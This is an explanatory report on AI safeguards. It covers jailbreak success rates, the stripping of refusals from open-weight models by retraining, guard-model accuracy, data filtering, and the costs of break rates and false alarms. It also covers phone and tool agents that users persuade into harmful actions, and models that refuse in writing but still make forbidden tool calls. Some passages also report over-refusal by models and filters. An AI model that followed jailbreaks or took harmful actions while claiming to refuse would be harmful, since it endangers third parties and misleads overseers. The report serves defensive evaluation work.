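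GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally risky on ability scores alone. If a score of 60% is unsafe, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could be hosted. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, both could be hosted. Measurement can't settle which threshold is right, and 39 questions are too few for a firm verdict on either model.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer should consider both how reliably a model refuses and what harm it could do if it didn't. One objection is that either reliable refusals or an inability to do serious harm is enough to make a model safe. They answer that a harmless model's refusals are practice for its more dangerous successor, and that a developer with strong safeguards still has to plan for those safeguards failing. The second answer seems stronger, because testers have often broken safeguards that looked sound.

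Another objection is that keeping a version that refuses nothing is dangerous, because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to it and let companies give sensitive results confidentially to government institutes, which would publish summaries that outsiders would have to trust.

Even so, measuring what built-in alignment contributes requires a third version of the model, with refusal training but no filters, because the safeguarded version has both. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its classifiers covered all three versions. SecureBio was able to detect the missing refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant only because it could test with the biology classifiers off.

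An easier step is to record which layer refused. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December, separates the model's own refusals from blocks by the service. But when the service blocks a request, this doesn't show whether the model would have refused it anyway.

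## DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other models whose weights can be downloaded

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with every copy of an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in April 2026, and FAR.AI published a test of its refusals in May.

### Three easy attacks

FAR.AI's testers asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks and with other kinds of terrorism. When they asked plainly, the model refused every request. They then tried three jailbreaks that need no complicated software or machine learning expertise.

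| Attack | Attacker's time | Access the attacker needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | about 15 minutes | The user's own message | 100% |
| Second attack | about 45 minutes | The user's message and the system instructions | 99.6% |
| Third attack | about 150 minutes | Both of these and a further feature of the programming interface | 99.6% |

The attack success rate was at least 98% in every subject. The quickest attack, which also worked best, was a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on V4-Pro unchanged, so either DeepSeek hadn't trained the new model against this public jailbreak or the training had failed. A casual user who found the post could have done the same, so V4-Pro's own alignment isn't enough even by the easiest standard.

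*Security Stress Test* doesn't give the number of requests or explain how FAR.AI scored the answers, so the small differences between the rates mean little. The testers also used DeepSeek's own service, not a downloaded copy, and any filters it had didn't stop the attacks.

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, which would put it level with the leading models of August 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by then Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and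 chemistry, as a precaution. CAISI's estimate covers general ability, so V4-Pro could be weaker or stronger than those models in biology. Still, it was probably close to the level at which two leading developers had decided not to rely on refusals alone.

### Do other open-weight models hold better?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as badly in a similar test. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model answered 0.3% of plain harmful requests but up to 99.4% under an attack that reuses one short text. The attack needs more access than a chat window gives, so it endangers downloaded copies more than chat products.

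Some open-weight models do much better in other tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran two well-known automated jailbreaks from a public benchmark. Kimi K2.6 scored 100 out of 100 for resistance, the same as the hosted Claude Opus 4.8, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5, yet FAR.AI jailbroke it almost every time, so a high score against these two attacks is weak evidence of how a model will do against others.

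The case for relying on the model's own alignment is somewhat stronger for Google's Gemma 4. *aiXamine* (2026) gave its 31-billion-parameter version 75.2 for robustness, higher than any other open-weight model and every hosted model except Gemini 3. The score covers both resistance to jailbreaks and whether a model still answers correctly after small changes of wording, so it doesn't measure refusal alone. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the earlier Gemma 3 was among the safest families, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS models accepted notably few harmless requests in one of *aiXamine*'s tests, so some of their safety may come from over-refusal.

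Open-weight models clearly differ in how well they resist jailbreak prompts. This difference matters to a company choosing a model to host, but much less to someone who can change the weights.

### What public weights change

Microsoft found in February 2026 that very little retraining removed the refusals of all 15 open-weight language models it tried, so an attacker who can retrain such a model doesn't need a jailbreak.

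Most people can't retrain a model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. To get unsafe answers for a test of guard models, researchers used public versions of Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model whose refusals someone had already removed. Gemma's good score against jailbreaks doesn't apply to such a copy.

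The largest models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, are harder to misuse privately because they need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The hardware requirement offers some protection against lone attackers, but well-resourced groups can also do the most harm.

Refusals can disappear by accident as well. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents, and even ordinary, harmless documents can weaken its safety training. A company that tested the original model also needs to test its fine-tuned version.

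DeepSeek released a safer version of V4-Pro in August 2026, but anyone who kept the April version can still use it with the same public jailbreak.

One response is to delay publishing the weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, Z.AI then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay lets the developer fix flaws while it still controls every copy, but it doesn't help with flaws that people find after the weights are published.

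### When a company hosts the model

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can use the same kinds of guardrails as the developer of a hosted model, and it can limit what users control. Two of FAR.AI's three attacks needed access that an ordinary chat product doesn't give, but the third, a public jailbreak, would still have worked. A simple filter could block that jailbreak's exact text, at least until someone reworded it.

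Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested the August version, gives the best measure of what guardrails add here. DeepSeek paid for the study but had no say in the tests or findings. Adaptive jailbreaks lowered the model's safety score by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the drops were measured without guardrails, the subject that gained least from adding them still scored about 20 points or more below its score without an attack. The guardrails therefore made a large difference, but a determined attacker could still get harmful answers.

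A hosting company can download a guard model, which is a classifier for prompts and answers, instead of building its own. Published guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Nvidia's Nemotron guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The smallest have about half a billion parameters and add little compute when run alongside a large chat model.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares several of them, but it also presents a competing guard model, which is a conflict of interest. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful texts that the guard missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

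| Guard model | Plain requests | Requests altered by an attack | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8% / 3% | 15% / 5% | 26% / under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 14% / 7% | 21% / 12% | 39% / 1% |
| Nemotron guard, 8 billion | 26% / 4% | 39% / 7% | 42% / under 1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 43% / 2% | 38% / 8% | 66% / 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 38% / 7% | 16% / 24% | 69% / 5% |

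A larger or newer guard isn't always better. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer altered requests than Llama Guard 3, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. The smallest Qwen3Guard missed far fewer harmful answers than either Llama Guard model.

A more independent test puts the guards in a similar order. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, some of them disguised by one of ten attack methods. They scored each guard with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

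$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88%, gpt-oss-safeguard 87%, Llama Guard 3 73%, Llama Guard 4 67% and the larger ShieldGemma 60%. Since 57% of the prompts were unsafe, a guard that flagged every prompt would have 57% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 73%. Llama Guard 3 only matched that, and Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma did worse. This may be partly because their developers drew the line between safe and unsafe in a different place. The reference labels also contain some errors, since most came from a vote among three language models.

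Most of the guards did worst on the chat model's written reasoning. Llama Guard 4 scored 51% on it, and the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard, scored 84%. A company that shows users the model's reasoning therefore has to check it too, and can't assume that a guard chosen for prompts will work well on reasoning.

Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many users. Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard, at its rates for plain requests, would catch 92 harmful requests and block about 3,000 harmless ones. Sending flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier, as Anthropic does, would avoid many of these refusals.

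Checking both the prompt and the answer catches more attacks than checking only one. If the largest Qwen3Guard's mistakes on prompts and answers were unrelated, about 4% of attacks would get past both checks (15% of 26%). For Llama Guard 3, about 25% would. The real figures are probably higher, because an attack that disguises the prompt may also produce a disguised answer. An attacker can also download the same guard and practise against it in private, which isn't possible with a developer's secret classifier.

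### When someone runs it privately

None of this helps against an attacker who runs the model on their own machines. The remaining option is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that the attacker gains little by removing its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They measured the effect with questions about harmless biology, as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated subjects.

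The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining meant to break them. The filtered models still resisted such retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

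This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The hostile retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can afford that can probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in documents and related tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect.

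Later work suggests that filtering could become more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, so filtering doesn't have to weaken refusal training.

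In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training a model against medical text while it learned from filtered data. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring lost abilities also took more effort in larger protein models. These trends are encouraging, but Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the largest model O'Brien and colleagues trained, and all three language-model studies used harmless stand-ins.

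Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool, and this weakness may remain in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a method that disrupts the model's handling of harmful topics, which helped. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

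They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to be abusive. Hacking is probably also hard to filter out, because it draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

Moonshot has tried to limit its models' hacking ability anyway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of the next model, K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, so the reduction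 probably came after the model had learned to program. A reduction made at that stage is easier for others to undo. Anyone who wants the earlier ability can also use K3, which Moonshot can't withdraw.

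## Break rates in late 2026 and what they mean for a deployment

A company building a product on a chat model has to decide whether to add its own guardrail. Two public trackers now give figures that can help, but applying them to a particular product takes some arithmetic.

### What the trackers measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in each of its tests of chemical and biological misuse. The company collects attacks through public red-teaming contests and uses them to test new models. Some attacks are a single message, and others run over several turns. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

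In the November 2026 results, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons broke OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 2.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. For biological weapons the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. All three are hosted models, so these rates most likely include the effect of their developers' classifiers. All three were slightly easier to break on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the best-defended subject for the two models that FAR.AI broke in July. The two organisations used different models, requests and attacks, so a good result on a subject in one test is weak evidence about the next test.

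The spread was wider in a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November. Among 24 models, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate per conversation would be higher, because Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt. For example, a ten-message conversation that ends in a break counts as one break in ten attempts.

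The contests hide the models' names, so participants can't easily look up tricks for a particular model, as a real attacker would. But the prize money gives them a strong incentive to keep trying. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts it at $300,000. Most people who try to jailbreak a company's chatbot will have less skill and patience than the contestants.

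Like FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, a break rate also gives a trivial break the same weight as a dangerous one.

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December penalises over-refusal. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child safety, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

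The index combines five tests, four of them public. One of the four builds on FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs in which experts write adversarial prompts and pair each with a harmless one. A panel of language models then judges each answer against criteria written for that prompt. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth test to check whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It plans to add more sophisticated techniques, so for now the index is closer to the casual-user standard than to a test against expert attackers.

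Two models can have the same score although one refuses too little and the other too much, so an operator should look at the two rates separately. The index also tests hosted models through their developers' own services, with any filters running, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker could do with each kind, but it will understate the safety of an open-weight model in a product with a good guard model in front of it.

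### From one attempt to fifty

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of a break, and earlier attempts have no effect on later ones. The chance of at least one break in n attempts is then:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical rate of 1.4%, 50 attempts give about a 51% chance of at least one break. If the operator adds a guardrail that misses 5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the rate per attempt falls to 0.07%, and the chance over 50 attempts falls to about 3.4%.

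| Model and subject | Break rate per attempt | At least one break in 50 attempts | The same, with the added guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 51% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 77% | 7.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 69% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 81% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 95% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 96% | 14% |

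This guardrail makes breaks 20 times rarer, so an attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. On GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker would again have a 50% chance after about 990 attempts at chemical misuse. The guardrail is most useful when something else limits how often an attacker can try.

The choice of model can matter more than the guardrail. The highest break rate in the November contest was 38 times the lowest. In FAR.AI's July comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across hosted models.

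### Why real attempts are not independent

Some requests, attackers and methods have a much better chance of success than others. If 14% of attackers have a method that works one time in ten, and the other 86% have one that never works, the average break rate is still 1.4%. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a break in 50 attempts is only about 14%, because most attackers will never succeed. As long as each attacker's chance stays fixed, this variation always makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

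Arena, a company that ranks AI models, measured this effect by sending 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each to 15 open-weight models, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. The least safe model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the five tries were independent, it would have complied at least once on about 95% of requests, but it did so on only 68.3% because it tended to comply with the same requests each time and refuse the same others. Averaged over all 15 models, the compliance rate was 15% per run, and 28.8% of requests got at least one compliant answer in five runs.

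The totals Gray Swan publishes alongside its November contest are also very uneven. Only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers achieved a break, and those who did averaged 133 each. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, but many of those who never achieved a break may have sent only a few before giving up, so the totals don't separate skill from effort. They are consistent with people finding something that works and then reusing it.

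Attackers who learn from refusals have the opposite effect. An expert who studies each refusal may have a better chance on the fortieth attempt than on the first. In Cisco's tests, attacks over several turns broke GPT-5.4 about nine times as often as single messages did, which is roughly what ten independent messages would achieve. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak for a subject, most later attempts on that subject will succeed, both for the attacker and for anyone who gets a copy.

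The 51% therefore probably overstates how often someone who keeps pasting in variations of one old trick would succeed, and it may understate how often a patient expert would. It also applies only to the settings the tester used. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by almost 45 percentage points. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money can't assume that a rate measured with it on still applies.

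### When two layers share a weakness

The 5% in the calculation is the share of successful jailbreaks that the guardrail misses. Vendors are more likely to report its miss rate on all attack prompts, which can be very different.

Suppose that 14 of 1,000 attack prompts beat the model and 50 get past the guardrail. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 0.7 prompts will do both on average. But the prompts that beat the model may also be the ones that look most harmless, and then all 14 could be among the 50. The guardrail would still catch 95% of attacks, but none of the 14 that beat the model. If it missed 40% of those 14, which is between these extremes, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be about 24%.

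Some attacks that break a chat model will likely get past its guardrail too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a 2025 contest in which attacks that worked on the most secure models often broke other developers' models as well. A guardrail is often also a language model trained on similar text. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* found that role-play and indirect requests, which also work against refusal training, got past the input filters of several commercial platforms.

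An operator can measure how often the guardrail misses the same attacks as the chosen model by collecting prompts that jailbreak the model and running the guardrail on only those. Layers that work differently should share fewer misses, as Anthropic found with its probe and classifier.

### How bans limit the number of attempts

Each attempt that a guardrail catches also gives the operator a reason to review the account. If every failed attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account gets about ten attempts on average. At a break rate of 1.4%, the attacker has about a 12% chance of breaking the model before being banned. With the guardrail that misses 5% of breaks, that chance is 0.7%.

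This holds only while new accounts are hard to get. Someone who can open 20 accounts has about a 13% chance of getting past even the guardrail. A service that requires an employer's login or a verified identity gains far more from bans than one that accepts any email address. Bans also can't stop an attacker from developing a jailbreak on another service with the same model and then using it on the first try against this one.

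A strict ban policy would punish honest users too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year will set off the filter about once on average. If one alarm led to a ban, 63% of such users would lose their accounts within a year. Waiting for five alarms would cut this to 0.4% if every harmless request were equally likely to set off the filter. But a toxicologist's ordinary questions will set it off far more often than a travel agent's, so someone should review the conversations before banning anyone.

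### The cost in blocked requests

If a service gets a million requests a day and ten of them are harmful, a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will block about 1,000 harmless ones. Even if it also blocks all ten harmful requests, only about 1% of its blocks will be correct.

Palo Alto Networks measured how commercial filters compare with this. The company, which sells security products, tested three unnamed cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting and the same language model behind each. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier research. The last two columns apply the results for input filters to the imagined service:

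| Platform | Jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful requests caught per day, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 5.3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 9.1 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 9.3 | 131,000 |

Moving from the second platform to the third would catch one more harmful request about every six days and block another 125,000 harmless ones every day. The second is clearly better than the third for this service. The choice between the first and the second depends on how much harm a missed request does.

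These figures come from tests that Palo Alto Networks finished by March 2025, and the platforms have probably changed since. The lowest rate rests on a single blocked prompt, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. False alarm rates also depend on the type of traffic. Of the third platform's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code, so the filter would be much worse for a tutoring site than for a shop.

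The output filters caught at most two of the 123 jailbreaks, but in many cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing harmful to catch. An operator can only tell whether an output filter works by testing it on harmful answers.

Both calculations can be combined into one number, the harmless requests blocked for each break prevented:

$$\frac{\text{blocked}}{\text{prevented}} = \frac{N f}{A\,p\,(1-m)}$$

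N is the number of harmless requests, f is the false-alarm rate, A is the number of attempted jailbreaks, p is the break rate per attempt, and m is the share of breaks that the guardrail misses. If the ten harmful requests a day are all jailbreak attempts, the break rate is 1.4%, and the guardrail misses 5% of breaks, then it wrongly blocks about 7,500 harmless requests for each break it stops. The guardrail is worth having if one break does more harm than 7,500 wrongly blocked requests.

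The formula uses the expected number of breaks, which is the same whether or not attempts are independent, so unlike the 51% figure, it doesn't assume independence. It still requires an average break rate that fits the operator's own attackers and a miss rate measured on successful jailbreaks.

### Three invented deployments

The traffic and false-alarm rates below are invented. The break rates are GPT-6.2 Astra's, with the chemical rate used for the first two products and the biological rate for the third. The guardrail again misses 5% of breaks.

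| Per year | Internal document summariser | Public customer-service bot | Biology research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 500,000 | 40 million | 5 million |
| Attempted jailbreaks | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Expected breaks, no added guardrail | 0.14 | 700 | 1.45 |
| Expected breaks, with the guardrail | 0.007 | 35 | 0.07 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 40,000 | 250,000 |
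| Blocked for each break prevented | 3,800 | 60 | 180,000 |

The internal summariser probably doesn't need another guardrail against direct jailbreaks. Its users are employees whom the company can identify, and few of them will try. An employee who wants forbidden information can just as easily attack a public chatbot at home, so a break here adds little to what they could already get. The guardrail would also block 500 useful summaries a year, or more if the documents concern crime, medicine or security. The conclusion would change if the company used an open-weight model that a public jailbreak defeats every time, although even then the harm would be small. This calculation doesn't cover hidden instructions in the documents, which are a separate risk.

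For the customer-service bot, the guardrail wrongly blocks only 60 requests for each break it prevents, because so many strangers try to break the bot. The typical harm from a break is modest, perhaps an offensive answer that someone posts online, but it's hard to argue that this matters less than sending 60 customers to a human agent. With the second platform's false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the guardrail would wrongly block about 360 requests per break prevented. With the third platform's rate, it would block nearly 7,900, and the company might do better without it.

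The number of breaks could be much higher than 700. Developers concentrate their safeguards on weapons, so other harmful answers are usually easier to get. The breaks would also come in bursts, after someone shares a trick that works. The bot's narrow purpose makes the guardrail easier to build, since a filter can block anything unrelated to orders and deliveries without assessing whether it is dangerous.

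The biology assistant most needs a guardrail, but its guardrail would also disrupt legitimate use the most. Legitimate questions about pathogens resemble harmful ones, so a false-alarm rate measured on everyday prompts would be far too low for this deployment. *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 19 models from May 2026, found that strict refusal rates on the same biology research prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A low rate isn't necessarily good, because three of the models failed to refuse the 15 control prompts that they should have refused.

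The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, although the estimate is uncertain because the study covers so few models. *RefusalBench* attributes the difference mainly to the route of access rather than the models' weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code. A company building a biology assistant may therefore find that the model developer's filters already block too much.

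Safeguards can also interfere with work well outside biology. When Artificial Analysis ran its general capability tests on Claude Fable 5, the safeguards sent roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Through the API, flagged requests were refused unless the customer had set up a fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Both accounts date from June 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifiers since.

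Whether the guardrail is worth 180,000 blocked questions depends on what a successful jailbreak could get from the model. If it yields only textbook material, the guardrail isn't worth it. If it could give real help to someone making a dangerous pathogen, the kind of ability covered by developers' own thresholds for extra safeguards, the blocking is easy to justify. But researchers who lose one question in 20 may move to a less protected model, where the guardrail has no effect.

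A second, more accurate classifier would reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it reviews everything the first one flags and releases nine in ten of the false alarms, but also one in ten of the real breaks. Wrongly blocked questions would fall from 250,000 to 25,000 a year, while expected breaks would rise from 0.07 to 0.21. Checking users' identities and institutions could lower expected breaks again by reducing the number of attempts. It wouldn't stop a researcher with genuine credentials and bad intentions, who would also know how to make a harmful question look like ordinary work.

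## Agents that act for a user under pressure from that user

A summariser, a customer-service bot and a research assistant produce text, which can do harm only if someone uses it. An agent is a chat model that can also take actions such as tapping buttons on a phone, running code, sending messages or buying things. If its user persuades it to do something harmful, it may do the damage before anyone reads the conversation.

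### Persuading an agent that operates a phone

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three agents resist attacks from their own user. Each agent receives a screenshot of a phone and the user's messages, and responds with text or proposed actions on the screen. The user might be a stranger at a shared kiosk or a fraudster using the agent on a victim's phone, and controls only their own messages.

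The researchers captured screens for 43 harmful cases on their own phones. The goals included reading out another person's ID, switching off a security setting, confirming a transfer without informed consent, and changing the recovery details of someone else's account. For each case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote four separate requests and two conversations, each with four user messages that gradually worked towards the goal. Half of the requests and conversations stated the goal openly, while the rest disguised it as something routine or urgent.

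An attack counted as successful if the agent's response materially advanced the harmful goal. Gemini first labeled each response, and two researchers then reviewed every label without knowing which model had responded.

The study's "guardrail" is a short instruction in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to refuse operations that are risky, violate privacy, exceed the agent's privileges or bypass confirmation. An operator can add it in a minute without retraining the model. But it isn't a separate system and can't block anything, so it works only if the model's training leads it to comply. The study therefore measures how far a prompt can strengthen built-in alignment, not what an external guardrail adds.

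| Model | Single request, no instruction | Single request, with instruction | Four messages, no instruction | Four messages, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 79.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 62.8% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 53.5% | 44.2% |

In FAR.AI's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but as a phone agent without the instruction it helped with 40.1% of single harmful requests. The phone requests concern everyday harms and half of them are disguised, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer's good results on weapons questions are weak evidence that an agent able to open someone's banking app will refuse harmful requests.

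The instruction seemed to cause few refusals of harmless requests. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2.2% of them and the other two models refused none. But the test had only 23 harmless scenarios, and zero refusals in 23 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true refusal rate of up to about 12%.

With the instruction in place, spreading the pressure over four messages raised the success rate by about 20 points for every model. Longer conversations made GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude easier to persuade with or without the instruction, and the instruction helped them about as much over four messages as on single requests. It cut the success rate by 25.6 points on single requests and 27.9 points over four messages for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 9.9 and 9.3 points for Claude. The benefit shrank substantially only for Qwen, from 39.5 points to 21.0, as An and colleagues acknowledge.

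Some of the rise may come from having more chances. If each request has a 14.5% chance of success, four independent requests give a 47% chance of at least one success, which is more than the 34.9% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. But early messages set up later ones and aren't full attempts, so this calculation can't separate the effects of repetition and gradual persuasion. For an operator, the four-message figure is more realistic either way, because few products limit users to one message.

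With the instruction, disguised requests succeeded more often than open ones on all three models, by 9.3 percentage points for Qwen and 3.5 for each of the other two. An and colleagues suggest that the instruction works mainly when the user names the harm. That is plausible, but 3.5 points is a difference of three requests out of 86.

The scores also cover what the agents proposed or said they would do, not completed actions. An adaptive human attacker would probably do better than these prewritten messages, but newer models may also resist better. OpenAI says jailbreaks are much less effective against GPT-6 Astra than against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even over long tasks.

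### Why refusal may not carry over from chat to action

Refusal training mostly teaches a model what to write. An agent also decides whether to make a tool call, which is a structured command that other software carries out, such as "retrieve this patient's record". A model can refuse a request in its written reply and still make the tool call that fulfills it.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six leading models they tested sometimes refused a request in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. They gave the models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then asked for data the user shouldn't have. GPT-5.2 did worst, with a forbidden call accompanying 79.3% of its written refusals when its system prompt encouraged tool use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7.2%. In some of these cases, the agent may have looked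 up a record before deciding not to share it. An agent that has only read data can still withhold it from the user, but refusing after making a payment doesn't reverse the payment.

With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, mostly because it used no tools at all in 74% of conversations. When the models did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

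Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the problem more directly by giving five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B did worst, although it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, nearly the highest rate of the five. The requests given with tools also named those tools, so the different wording may explain part of the gap.

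In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. When the models still made a call, it was usually unsafe. Together with Claude's results, this suggests that refusal training affects whether an agent acts more than which action it chooses.

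Some chat refusal training does transfer to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. Where the models still used tools normally for harmless requests, the training reduced harmful calls but did not eliminate them. Warnings in the prompt or in the tool's description also reduced harmful calls, by 14.2 percentage points on average. With both warnings, the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests. The tool only fetched a web page, so these calls were less dangerous than a payment or a deletion.

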